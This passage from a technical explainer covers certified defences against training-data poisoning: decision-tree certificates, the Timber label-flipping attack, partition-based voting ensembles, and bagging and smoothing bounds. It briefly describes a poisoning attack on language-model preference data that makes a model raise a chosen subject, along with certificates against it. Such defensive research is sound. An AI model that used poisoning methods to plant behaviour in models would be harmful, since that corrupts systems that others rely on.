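| Missing records | Adult Income | 86.9 | 72.8 | 60.9 | – |
| Wrong labels | Drug Consumption | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
| Wrong labels | COMPAS | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Wrong labels | Adult Income | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | – |
| Wrong labels, restricted | COMPAS | 81.9 | 71.5 | 50.5 | 24.2 |
| Wrong labels, restricted | Adult Income | 97.0 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 25.8 |

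The percentage budgets can be misleading because the datasets differ in size. For Drug Consumption, 0.1% is about one record and 1% is about 12. The 94.5% certified at the low end therefore covers only one or two errors, and the rate for wrong labels falls to 7.1% at about 12. For Adult Income, 0.4% is about 130 records, so certifying a third of the inputs is a stronger result than the percentage suggests.

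Meyer and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets mainly to how cleanly the best split separates the labels. COMPAS fits this explanation, with the worst separation of the three and the lowest rates. But Adult Income has better separation than Drug Consumption and still has lower rates for most budgets, perhaps partly because its tree is one level deeper.

More predictions can also be certified when only the labels might be wrong. On the COMPAS dataset, 71.5% of predictions were certified when 0.1% of labels could be wrong, but only about half were certified when 0.1% of records could be missing and another 0.1% could be fake.

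Certification rates also differ widely between demographic groups, which the average doesn't show. With up to 0.4% of the COMPAS labels wrong, Antidote-P certified predictions for 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and no Black people. With a single split, the certificate depends only on which side of each candidate split a person's record falls, so records from these groups must tend to fall on different sides. The authors also retrained on randomly altered training data and found more datasets that changed a prediction for Black people than for White people. This suggests that the approximations aren't the only cause of the gap.

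These results depend heavily on which errors the user considers possible. When Meyer and colleagues assumed that only Black people's positive labels could be wrong, they certified about 50% of every group at a budget of 0.4%, but 32.9% of White people and no Black people at budgets of 1.1% and above. When they assumed that only White people's negative labels could be wrong, the gap nearly disappeared and Black men had the highest rate. Both assumptions are meant to describe unequal policing, and the proof cannot show which is correct.

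A certificate is also less useful when the model is inaccurate. The COMPAS tree is right only 64% of the time, so many of its certified predictions may be wrong.

### Attacks bound the radius from above

A certificate puts a lower bound on an input's true radius, and a successful attack puts an upper bound on it. For example, if an attack changes the prediction with r label flips, the true radius for label flips is less than r. If the two bounds are close, little uncertainty remains about the true radius.

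Few people have looked for such attacks on trees. In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) present what they describe as the first poisoning attack that uses knowledge of how a tree learner works. The attacker knows the training data and the learner's settings, and can flip a limited number of labels to try to lower accuracy over the whole test set.

The obvious approach is a greedy search. The attacker flips one label, retrains, records the accuracy and undoes the flip before trying the next. After testing every label, the attacker keeps the most damaging flip and repeats the search. With 5,000 training examples and 500 flips, this means training up to 2.5 million trees.

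Timber gets the same result with less retraining. For any split, a flip can change the counts in only four ways, because the example is positive or negative and falls on the left or the right. Timber uses this to mark, at each node, the examples whose flip could not change the best split there. To test a flip, it follows the example down the tree to the first node where the flip might matter and retrains only from that node down. On Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails, this cut the time for the full attack from almost seven hours to just over three. On Musk2, a dataset about molecules, the greedy attack did not finish in ten hours, while Timber took 1 hour 41 minutes.

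Calzavara and colleagues ran these attacks on random forests, which combine the votes of many independently trained trees. Flipping 10% of the training labels reduced accuracy from 94% to 81% on Spambase, from 99% to 86% on a wine dataset and from 96% to 71% on a breast-cancer dataset. On Musk2, accuracy fell only from 96% to 88%, but just 15% of its examples belong to the smaller class, so accuracy can stay high even when the model misses many of them. The F1 score, which combines what share of a class's members the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class, fell from 0.88 to 0.39.

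These numbers are upper bounds on certified accuracy, which can't exceed accuracy under an actual attack of the same size. For the breast-cancer forest, no sound method could report a certified accuracy above 71% against flips of 10% of the labels. The true limit may be much lower, because Timber is greedy and uses one set of flips against all the test inputs. Calzavara and colleagues leave attacks on chosen inputs of tree ensembles to future work.

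The published results don't allow a direct comparison of the two bounds. The certificates for wrong labels cover single, shallow trees, mostly with budgets of 1% or less. The Timber experiments use forests, different datasets and budgets from 1% to 10%, and they report averages instead of results for each input. Antidote's original results are even less comparable because they concern inserted examples. Running Timber on the trees that Antidote-P certifies, and recording when each prediction first changes, would allow a closer comparison. Meyer and colleagues tried random changes to the data, but this left many inputs that they could neither certify nor refute.

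### Forests and boosted trees

People who use trees in practice mostly combine many of them, but there is very little work on certifying these ensembles against poisoning. Calzavara and colleagues cite only Antidote and Antidote-P as methods for verifying trees against poisoning. No certificate designed specifically for ordinary random forests or boosted trees appears to have followed in 2025 or 2026.

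In principle, one could extend the existing proofs to a forest by certifying each tree separately. With the random choices fixed, if more than half the trees provably give x the same label on every nearby dataset, the vote cannot change. The obstacle is depth, because the best forests in the Timber experiments had maximum depths of 7, 9, 20 and 20, and Drews and colleagues tested Antidote only up to depth 4.

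Boosted trees are harder to certify because the learner trains each tree to correct the errors of the trees before it. One changed example can alter the first tree, and so change the errors that the second tree has to correct across much of the training set. A proof would have to track that uncertainty through every tree in the sequence. Timber is hard to extend to boosted trees for much the same reason.

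Recent work on these models mostly measures the damage from particular attacks. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), the accuracy of a random forest falls almost linearly until about 60% of the labels are wrong, while a gradient boosting machine holds up well. Newer work on certificates focuses on other models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) covers neural networks and ensembles whose members train on separate parts of the data.

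## How does training on separate parts of the data give a certificate?

A random forest predicts by vote, but voting alone gives little protection against poisoning. Each tree trains on a random sample of the same data. If each sample is as large as the training set and drawn with replacement, a given example reaches about 63% of the trees, so one crafted example could influence most of the votes. In Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation, no two models train on the same example, so each example can influence only one vote. Counting the votes then gives a certificate. The argument works for any kind of model, including deep neural networks.

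### Splitting, training and voting

The method uses a hash function h, a fixed rule that turns an example into a whole number and always gives the same number for the same example. The learner then works as follows:

1. Put each training example t into part number h(t) mod k, the remainder when h(t) is divided by k.
2. Train one base model on each of the k parts, without access to the other parts.
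3. To label an input x, run all k base models on it and return the label with the most votes. If labels tie, return the one with the lowest index.

For images, Levine and Feizi let h(t) be the sum of the pixel values. With k = 50, an image whose pixel values add up to 100,337 goes to part 37. The index in step 3 is a number the company assigns to each label in advance, for example 0 for harmless and 1 for malicious.

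### The theorem and its proof

Write N_c for the number of base models that vote for label c on input x, and let c be the winner. For a rival label c′, the term 1[c′ < c] equals 1 if the rival has the lower index, so that it would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The certified radius is

ρ = ⌊ ( N_c − max over c′ ≠ c of ( N_c′ + 1[c′ < c] ) ) / 2 ⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The theorem of Levine and Feizi states that the ensemble gives x the label c on every training set U whose symmetric difference from T is at most ρ.

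To prove it, suppose that d insertions and deletions turn T into U. Each inserted or deleted example has one hash value and so belongs to one part. At most d parts therefore differ between T and U. Because training is deterministic, an unchanged part produces the same base model, which casts the same vote. So at most d votes change.

A changed vote does most damage when it moves from c to a rival c′. This lowers N_c by one and raises N_c′ by one, which closes the gap between them by two. After d changes the gap has closed by at most 2d. The label c still beats c′ if it keeps at least as many votes, or at least one more where c′ would win a tie. It is therefore enough that, in the original vote,

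N_c − N_c′ − 1[c′ < c] ≥ 2d.

If d ≤ ρ, this holds for every rival by the definition of ρ, which completes the proof.

The proof uses only the distance between T and U, so the company can start from the possibly poisoned set it has.

### An example with ten models

Suppose the company trains ten base models on its files. Seven vote that a new program is malicious, and three vote that it is harmless. One changed file could make the vote 6 to 4, and a second could make it 5 to 5.

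If malicious has the lower index, it wins a 5 to 5 tie, so the prediction withstands two changes. A third could make malicious lose 6 to 4. The formula gives ⌊(7 − 3)/2⌋ = 2. If harmless has the lower index, the attacker needs only a tie, so only one change is safe, and the formula gives ⌊(7 − 3 − 1)/2⌋ = 1.

The numbering of the labels therefore favours one of them. A company that worries more about missed malware than false alarms could give the label "malicious" the lower index. With two labels, it could also train an odd number of models, so that no tie can occur and the extra term never changes the radius.

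### No more than half the models

The largest possible radius comes from a unanimous vote, where N_c = k. The formula then gives ⌊k/2⌋ if c has the lowest index of all the labels and ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋ otherwise. With 50 base models, no prediction can have a certified radius above 25, regardless of the training set's size. Certifying a prediction against 500 inserted files requires at least 1,000 models.

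This is an upper limit on what the method can prove. The ensemble may survive many more changes, for instance if they all land in the same part, because even 1,000 files inserted into one part can change only one vote. The proof can't rely on this, since an attacker who knows the hash can craft files that land in different parts. It covers that case, so the company doesn't have to keep the hash secret.

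In an example from Levine and Feizi, the worst case with separate parts is only slightly worse than the average case with random draws. They split 60,000 labels among 1,200 models, 50 labels each, and suppose that 200 labels are flipped. At most 200 models, or 16.7%, have a flipped label. If each model had instead drawn its 50 labels at random, an average of 15.4% would have one. With random draws, a finite number of models also gives only an estimate of the vote shares, so the certificate has some chance of being wrong.

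### Why altering one example costs two changes

Altering an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, and the hash may assign the new version to a different part. With the pixel-sum hash, brightening one pixel by one grey level moves an image to the next part. This changes both parts, so one altered image can change two votes.

If the hash ignores labels, as the pixel sum does, an image stays in its part when its label is flipped, so each flip changes at most one vote. A radius of nine then covers nine flipped labels, even though the symmetric difference counts each flip as two changes.

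Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. The certificate holds if the number of changes, multiplied by the largest number of parts that a single change can affect, is at most ρ. Their proof requires only that the content of one example cannot affect which part another goes to. They point out that the examples need not be statistically independent, which matters for data such as social networks.

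### What an implementation has to get right

The proof requires that changing one example leaves the other parts unchanged, and that training on an unchanged part always produces the same base model. Both conditions are easy to break in practice.

The first fact depends on the hash. Suppose the company dealt out its files in order of arrival, the first to part 0, the second to part 1 and so on. Deleting the first file would move every later file to a different part, so a single change could affect every vote. The hash must therefore assign each example to a part using only that example's contents. Gosch and colleagues allow one exception, letting the hash also use data the attacker cannot touch.

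Information can leak between parts in less obvious ways too. Levine and Feizi based their networks on earlier training code that rescaled pixel values with constants computed from the whole training set, even when training on a small subset. One poisoned image would have slightly altered the input to every base model, so they computed the constants separately for each part. Tuning the learning rate or network size on the full, possibly poisoned dataset would create a similar leak.

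The second fact requires deterministic training. Neural-network training depends on the order of the examples, so Levine and Feizi sort each part before training on it and use the part's number as the random seed. The theorem would also hold if every model had the same seed, but the ensembles were usually slightly less accurate that way. On handwritten digits with 3,000 models, accuracy was 92.90% with a shared seed and 93.36% with distinct seeds. This may be because the seed controls random image cropping during training, so models with the same seed pick up the same bias and tend to make the same mistakes.

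Fixing the seed does not fully guarantee that training is repeatable. Levine and Feizi used the PyTorch library, and PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that identical seeds may give different results on different releases or platforms, or on a CPU and a GPU. Some operations can also vary from run to run unless the user switches to deterministic versions. The learner L in the certificate therefore has to include the software version and the hardware. If retraining on the same data could change a few votes, the label that the clean data "would have given" would be unclear.

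### The 2021 results

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets, the full MNIST set (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs) and GTSRB (39,209 photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign). The version published in 2021 gives these results for insertions and deletions. The average part size is the size of the training set divided by k.

| Dataset | k | Average part size | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified robustness |
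|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

The best medians are 0.85% of the training set for MNIST, 0.05% for the traffic signs and 0.018% for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, the guarantee does not cover most test images if an attacker can add ten photographs to the training set of 50,000.

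Voting can make up for weak models. On MNIST with k = 3,000, each base model trains on about 20 images, or two of each digit, and gets only half the test images right. The vote gets 93% right, because the correct label receives about half the votes while the mistakes are spread over the nine other digits. Voting helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If they all failed on the same images, the vote would be no more accurate than a single model. The gain is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the vote is about 14 percentage points more accurate than one model at k = 50.

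### More models or better ones

Increasing k raises the maximum possible radius but leaves less data for each model. Weaker models split their votes more, which shrinks the gap that the certificate depends on. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 models raises the maximum from 600 to 1,500, but the median radius only rises from 448 to 509, and accuracy falls by 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10, the median radius falls as k increases.

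For some purposes, the median understates how well larger ensembles do. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) trained the CIFAR-10 ensembles again and reported certified accuracy at several budgets. The zeros below follow from the ceiling of 25.

| Poisoning budget | Certified accuracy, k = 50 | Certified accuracy, k = 250 |
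|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.15% | 55.84% |
| 10 | 46.44% | 44.31% |
| 20 | 19.36% | 34.01% |
| 30 | 0% | 25.81% |
| 50 | 0% | 13.55% |

At ten changes the smaller ensemble is still slightly ahead, but at 20 the larger one certifies many more photographs. The best k therefore depends on how large an attack the company expects, and the company has to choose k before training. It loses the 14 points of accuracy whether or not an attack comes.

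The number of labels also matters. When the traffic-sign data is split into 50 parts, each part has about 18 images per sign, and the vote is 89% accurate. With 100 parts, each has only nine images per sign, and accuracy drops to 56%. Levine and Feizi suspect that lighting is part of the problem, because so few images may not show every sign in poor light. Evening out the contrast of every image beforehand helped even with 50 parts, raising accuracy to 91.84% and the median from 20 to 23.

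Some datasets have too few labels to split. Gosch and colleagues tried plain partitioning on Cora-ML, a set of research papers linked by citations, where the task is to assign each paper to one of seven topics. With 281 parts, each base model had only about four labelled papers, too few to cover every topic. Even with 80 parts, accuracy was only about 40%, compared with 79% for a single model trained on all the labels. Splitting the links between papers also failed, because beyond 50 parts almost nothing in each part was still connected.

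Gosch and colleagues addressed the shortage of labels by generating more within each part. They trained a model on the few real labels in a part, used it to label more papers, and then trained the final base model on both sets of labels. The generated labels depend only on that part's real labels and on data the attacker cannot change, so a poisoned label still affects only one vote.

### When only the labels are in doubt

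A company may trust its inputs but not its labels, for example if it collects the files itself and pays outsiders to label them. Every base model can then safely learn from all the inputs, as long as it sees the labels of only one part. Levine and Feizi call this version Semi-Supervised Deep Partition Aggregation.

They first train a network on all the images without labels. For the digits, the network learns to predict how far an image has been rotated. For the photographs and traffic signs, it learns to recognise two altered copies of the same image. The trained network gives a numerical description of each image that captures more than its raw pixels. All the base models share this network, so it only needs to be trained once. Each base model then learns to map the descriptions to labels using its own part of the data. Flipping a label cannot affect the shared network, so it still affects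 at most one vote, and the formula for ρ now counts label flips.

With trusted inputs, Levine and Feizi can also replace the hash. They sort the images by pixel values and deal them out in turn, so that the parts have equal sizes. Assigning parts by position is safe only because the attacker cannot add, remove or alter images, which could shift the order. Equal parts help because a model usually loses more accuracy from a few missing examples than it gains from a few extra ones. On MNIST with 3,000 models, the median was 606 with hashing and 645 with sorting. The theorem assumes that no image occurs twice with different labels, which was true of all three datasets.

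| Dataset | k | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified robustness (label flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 96.35% | 97.09% | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 94.96% | 96.76% | 50 |
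| GTSRB | 200 | 91.54% | 96.34% | 99 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 83.60% | 95.80% | 176 |

The trade-off between k and accuracy almost disappears for CIFAR-10. Going from 50 to 1,000 models lowers accuracy by less than two points and raises the median certificate from 25 to 392 flips. With 1,000 models, a base model is right 23% of the time without the shared network and 76% with it. The earlier smoothing method of Rosenfeld and colleagues had a median of 175 flips on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST.

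Many of these medians are at or near the ceiling of k/2, so the base models are almost unanimous on most test images. The CIFAR-10 median of 25 with 50 models must be the first budget at which certified accuracy drops below half, because only images with the lowest-index label, a tenth of the test set, can reach a radius of 25. Half the photographs are therefore certified against 24 flips. The other medians, including those for insertions and deletions, may also be one too high.

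Levine and Feizi pushed the idea to its limit on MNIST-1-7, with 13,007 parts of one label each. They first sorted the images into two clusters without using labels. Each "model" has one labelled image, and it gives that image's label to test images in the same cluster and the other label to the rest. This ensemble was right on 95.5% of the test images, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of all the labels. That radius implies a vote of 12,456 to 551. It is possible because ones and sevens, unlike the classes in most real tasks, separate into clusters almost perfectly without labels, so the labels are needed only to decide which cluster is which.

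None of this helps the company whose customers submit the files, because an inserted file would help train the shared network and so influence every base model. It would also shift the positions of other files in the sorted list. That company has to use the plain version and accept its much smaller radii.

### A different learner

Antidote tries to certify a decision-tree learner that people already use. If the proof fails, the company still has the same tree with the same accuracy. Deep Partition Aggregation makes the proof easy by replacing the learner with k models that are trained on separate parts of the data and vote on each prediction. Its certificate applies to that vote, not to the single network the company might otherwise have trained on all its data.

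Antidote needs a separate, often slow run for every input, whereas a voting ensemble's certificate takes only a subtraction and a division once the votes are counted. Most of the ensemble's computation goes into training, and it is modest at this scale. At the times Levine and Feizi report, 50 CIFAR-10 models take about 75 minutes on a single GPU, and 3,000 MNIST models take 13 or 14 hours. Different GPUs can train models on different parts at the same time. Every prediction afterwards requires running all k models. The ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 70%, while a good network trained on all the photographs gets well over 90%.

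The MNIST ensemble's certificates cover more changes than Antidote's, but this doesn't show that the networks are harder to poison than the trees, since the two methods certify different learners.

Proofs have been much harder to get for neural networks trained in the usual way. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an earlier exact method for label flips is practical only with a few hundred training examples, and that methods that bound the network's parameters during training can become useless after a few steps. Changing the learner to train on separate parts of the data avoids both problems, because the proof doesn't need to track what happens inside a network.

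The proof also has to assume that one changed example is enough to change a model's vote. A model trained on 1,000 photographs may well withstand a single bad one, but the certificate does not take this into account. Some evidence suggests that the assumption is pessimistic. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an attack that alters 10% of the data used to adjust a small language model to human preferences, to make it bring up a chosen subject. With Donald Trump as the subject, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against a vote of 20 models trained on separate parts of the data. A certificate for 20 models could cover at most ten changed examples. However, the attack was an existing one, and an attacker who designed the poison for the ensemble might do better.

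## Can better voting schemes or knowledge of the base models enlarge the certificate?

The plain voting certificate uses only the number of votes for each label. It assumes that one changed example always changes the vote of the model trained on it. A defender usually also knows which models share examples and which label each model ranks second, and sometimes knows how many wrong labels a model can train on before its answer changes. The defender can use this information to rule out attacks that the plain certificate must treat as possible.

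### Overlapping parts

In Finite Aggregation, Wang and colleagues give each example to several models. They hash the training set into kd small parts, where d is a whole number the defender chooses, and send each part to d of the kd models. Each model then trains on d parts, or about 1/k of the data, and each example reaches 1/k of the models. Both fractions are the same as in plain partitioning.

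Suppose k = 5 and d = 3, so there are 15 small parts and 15 models. Arrange the models in a circle and let each small part feed three neighbours. For some program, the votes around the circle repeat the pattern malicious, malicious, harmless, for a total of 10 to 5. One changed file affects three neighbouring models. Any three neighbours include one that already votes harmless, so the attacker can change at most two votes, and malicious still wins 8 to 7. If all three had voted malicious, the attacker could have made the result 8 to 7 for harmless. With five separate parts, a 3 to 2 vote would have had a radius of zero.

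To get the general bound, take the winner c and a rival c′. For each small part j, let w_j be twice the number of its d models that vote for c, plus the number that vote for some third label. This is the most that changes in part j can close the gap between c and c′. The prediction is certified at budget n if, for every rival,

(sum of the n largest w_j) ≤ N_c − N_c′ − 1[c′ < c].

Each w_j is at most 2d, so this bound is at least as good as assuming that every change switches d votes from c to c′.

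This requires d times as many models. With k = 50 and d = 32, Wang and colleagues trained 1,600 networks on CIFAR-10 and raised certified accuracy at ten changes from 46.44% to 50.31%. The largest gains were 3.05 points on MNIST and 4.77 points on the traffic signs. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed. At 20 changes on CIFAR-10 the gain was only about half a point, probably because a prediction that survives 20 changes needs a nearly unanimous vote, and then almost every group of d models already votes for the winner.

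### A second round of voting

If a photograph gets 20 votes for cat, 15 for dog and 15 for other animals, the plain certificate depends only on the gap between cat and dog. The 15 models that voted for other animals may score cat far above dog, but this doesn't affect the certificate. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round between the two leading labels, in which every model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher.

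Suppose three of seven models vote cat, two dog, one horse and one frog. One change could move a vote from cat to dog and make dog the winner, so the plain radius is zero. If the horse and frog models both score cat above dog, cat wins the second round against dog 5 to 2, and would still win 4 to 3 after one change.

The attacker has other options, though, and the certificate has to cover them:

- Push two labels ahead of cat in the first round, so that cat never reaches the second. Let A be the fewest changes that could do this.
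- Get some label c′ into the second round and make it beat cat there. Let B be the fewest changes that could get c′ in, and C the fewest that could make it win.

In the second plan, the same changes may serve both purposes, so the plan needs at least max(B, C) changes. The certified radius is one less than the smaller of A and the lowest max(B, C) over all rivals. In the example, if cat wins ties and at least five models also prefer cat to horse and cat to frog, every plan needs at least two changes, so the radius is one.

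The second round needs no extra training. Rezaei and colleagues found that it raised certified accuracy over plain voting by up to 4.73 points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on the traffic signs. For CIFAR-10 with k = 250, training took about 3 hours on one GPU, against 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. The gains are largest at large budgets. At small budgets, the run-off can do slightly worse than plain voting because it counts votes from models that learned little about the two remaining labels. It doesn't help a detector with only two labels, since the first-round votes are already between those two.

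Rezaei and colleagues also tried strengthening each voter. For each part, they trained several networks with different seeds, averaged their scores and counted the result as one vote. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50.

| Method | Networks trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
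| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 38.83% | 21.97% |
| Averaged networks with run-off | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |
| Averaged networks with run-off | 1,600 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 56.13% | 47.61% |

The paper's headline gain of 27 points over Finite Aggregation comes from the last row. Most of that gain is due to the stronger voters, since the run-off itself added at most 3.70 points to them on CIFAR-10. Doubling the number of networks from 800 to 1,600 added 20 points at 20 changes on CIFAR-10, but the same doubling added less than half a point on the traffic signs, so something besides averaging may have differed between the two CIFAR-10 runs.

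### When there are thousands of labels

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token, a short piece of text, from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Votes can scatter over many tokens, which gives a second round of voting more room to improve the certificate. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* tests this with ensembles of 20 models, each tuned on a separate part of a dataset of human preferences. With one small model, Gemma2-2B, plain voting certified the first token of the reply against nine changes to the training data for 9.6% of prompts, and the run-off did so for 42.4%. With another, OLMo-1B, the run-off raised the share from 45.5% to 62.0%.

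Often it doesn't matter if an attacker changes the wording of a reply, as long as the reply isn't harmful. The same paper therefore introduces Targeted Partition Aggregation, which calculates how many changes are needed to make a particular token win. Suppose ten models vote for "You", nine for "To" and one for a harmful token. One change can make "To" win, so the plain radius is zero. To make the harmful token win, the attacker has to take votes from both leaders. With six changes, the harmful token can only tie with "You" at seven votes each. With seven, it can get eight votes, leaving six for each of the others. If the harmful token loses ties, the certificate against it covers six changes.

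This guarantee is only as good as the list of harmful outputs. A harmful reply in words that nobody listed falls outside it.

### One attack for the whole test set

The certificates described so far let the attacker choose different changes to the training set for each test input. Suppose five changes can overturn the prediction for a photograph of a ship, and five others can overturn the prediction for a photograph of a frog, but no five can overturn both. Neither prediction can be certified against five changes, yet at least one of them must survive any single attack of that size.

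In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) calculate the largest number of predictions that one attack can change. They give each base model a variable that is 1 if the attacker controls it and 0 otherwise, limit how many can be 1, and use an integer-programming solver to find the choice that changes the most predictions. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. They therefore also split the test set into small groups, solve each group separately and add up the changed predictions. The total is a valid upper bound, because allowing a different attack for each group can only overstate the number that one attack can change.

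With 50 CIFAR-10 models trained on separate parts of the data, counting individual certificates guarantees 4,705 correct predictions out of 10,000 against ten changes to the training set. Calculating the guarantee jointly for groups of test images raises this to 5,113. Calculating it for the whole test set at once gives only 4,848, because the solver ran out of time before finding a tight bound.

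This joint guarantee covers a certain number of predictions without identifying which ones. It suits a service operator concerned with overall accuracy, but not the company with the malware detector, because its attacker cares about one particular file.

Chen and colleagues also propose hash bagging, which lets the defender choose the number of models and the amount of data per model independently. If the defender wants more models than one partition provides, more hash functions divide the same data again. Each inserted or deleted example can affect at most one model per partition. Reusing data across partitions did not improve the certificates in their tests, which were strongest when the models used exactly one full partition. Hash bagging did better than ordinary bagging, which trains each model on a random sample. With 50 models and five changes on CIFAR-10, hash bagging certified 7,268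 predictions as unchangeable, while ordinary bagging certified none.

Random sampling fails because a few examples happen to be drawn by far more models than average. If 50 models each draw 1,000 of the 50,000 photographs, each photograph is drawn by one model on average, but about 24 should be drawn by six or more. Changing five of those could affect more than half the models.

### Averaging over all random samples

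Bagging does much better when we certify the vote over all possible random samples instead of 50 particular ones. Let p_c be the probability that a model trained on a random sample of s examples, drawn with replacement, gives x the label c. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) certifies the label with the largest p_c.

Suppose the attacker alters n of the |T| training examples. A random sample avoids all of them with probability (1 − n/|T|)^s. At worst, every sample that contains an altered example switches from the winner c to a rival c′. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the label therefore cannot change if, for every rival,

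p_c − p_c′ > 2 · (1 − (1 − n/|T|)^s).

For MNIST, with 60,000 images, samples of 100 and 100 altered images, the right side is about 0.31, so the winner needs a lead of about 31 percentage points. Jia and colleagues prove that no larger certificate is possible without assuming something about the base learner. They count an altered example as one change, although it adds two to the symmetric difference.

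Computing p_c exactly is infeasible because it would require training a model on each of the 60,000¹⁰⁰ possible samples. Jia and colleagues instead trained 1,000 models and used their votes to calculate a lower limit for the winner's probability and an upper limit for the runner-up's. These limits hold with a confidence the defender chooses. If an unlucky draw of samples makes them fail, the calculated lead may be larger than the real one, and the certificate may be wrong. The method reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST at 100 changes to the training set.

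If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a service that issues a million over several years could issue about 1,000 false ones. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer fixed partitions. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, plain partition voting certifies over 46% of test images at ten changes, while the sampling methods, with an error rate of 0.1%, certify less than 40%. At 20 changes, the figures are about 34% and less than 25%. The comparison is slightly unfair to bagging, because a bagging certificate for ten changes can cover ten altered photographs, while a partition certificate for ten changes covers only five.

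Differential privacy gives a similar certificate. It is a property of randomised training procedures, designed to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in the data. In its simplest form, changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. After n changes, the winner's probability is at least e^(−nε) · p_c and a rival's is at most e^(nε) · p_c′, so the winner stays ahead if

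n < ln(p_c / p_c′) / (2ε).

If training has a 90% chance of producing a model that labels the input "malicious" and a 10% chance of producing one that labels it "harmless", and ε = 0.1, the certificate covers ten changes. As with bagging, one normally has to estimate these probabilities by training repeatedly, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

Ma and colleagues showed in 2019 that private training certifies a classifier against poisoning. Jia and colleagues report that this method certified nothing at 100 changes to the training set, even on the easier MNIST-1-7. The method also works only for learners that can be trained privately, and Chen and colleagues note that privacy often reduces accuracy.

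### Random labels without sampling

Randomised smoothing does not always require sampling. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* randomises the training labels but not the inputs. Its smoothed classifier returns the answer for x that a classifier would be most likely to give if each training label were flipped independently with probability q before training. If an attacker has already flipped a few labels, the random flips partly mask the change.

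Let p be the probability of the more likely answer when there are two labels. The prediction cannot change under r flips if

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln(q/(1 − q))).

For p = 0.99, this certifies four flips when q = 0.3 and 80 when q = 0.45. But a classifier learns much less from labels that are wrong 45% of the time, so p usually falls as q rises.

For a deep network, one would again have to estimate p by sampling. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using linear classifiers trained with least squares. Such a classifier's score for x is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Randomly flipping the labels makes the score a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff bound limits the probability that this sum falls on the wrong side of the threshold. This gives a lower bound on p without training any randomised models, so the certificate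 holds with certainty.

The classifier can work on features from a pretrained network, which makes up for some of its simplicity. On Dogfish, it kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. Without an attack, it classified 94.5% of MNIST-1-7 correctly, compared with 99.1% for the undefended classifier.

### Counting the flips each model can absorb

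A base model trained on 5,000 labels may withstand dozens of flips, and EnsembleCert, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, takes this into account. For each base model and each label, it starts from the fewest label flips in that model's part of the training data that would make the model vote for that label. It then finds the smallest total number of flips that would change enough votes to alter the ensemble's prediction.

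Suppose the company trusts its files but pays outsiders to label them as virus, adware or harmless. It trains five models on separate parts of the labels. The table shows each model's vote on a new file and the number of label flips needed to change it.

| Model | Vote | Flips to get virus | Flips to get adware | Flips to get harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | virus | – | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | virus | – | 8 | 6 |
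| 3 | virus | – | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | harmless | 7 | 3 | – |
| 5 | adware | 6 | – | 5 |

Virus wins with three votes, against one each for the others. If virus also wins ties, the plain certificate covers one flip.

To overturn the result, a rival label has to make up its two-vote deficit and gain one more vote. Changing a virus vote to a vote for the rival closes the gap by two. Changing a virus vote to the third label, or a third-label vote to the rival, closes it by one.

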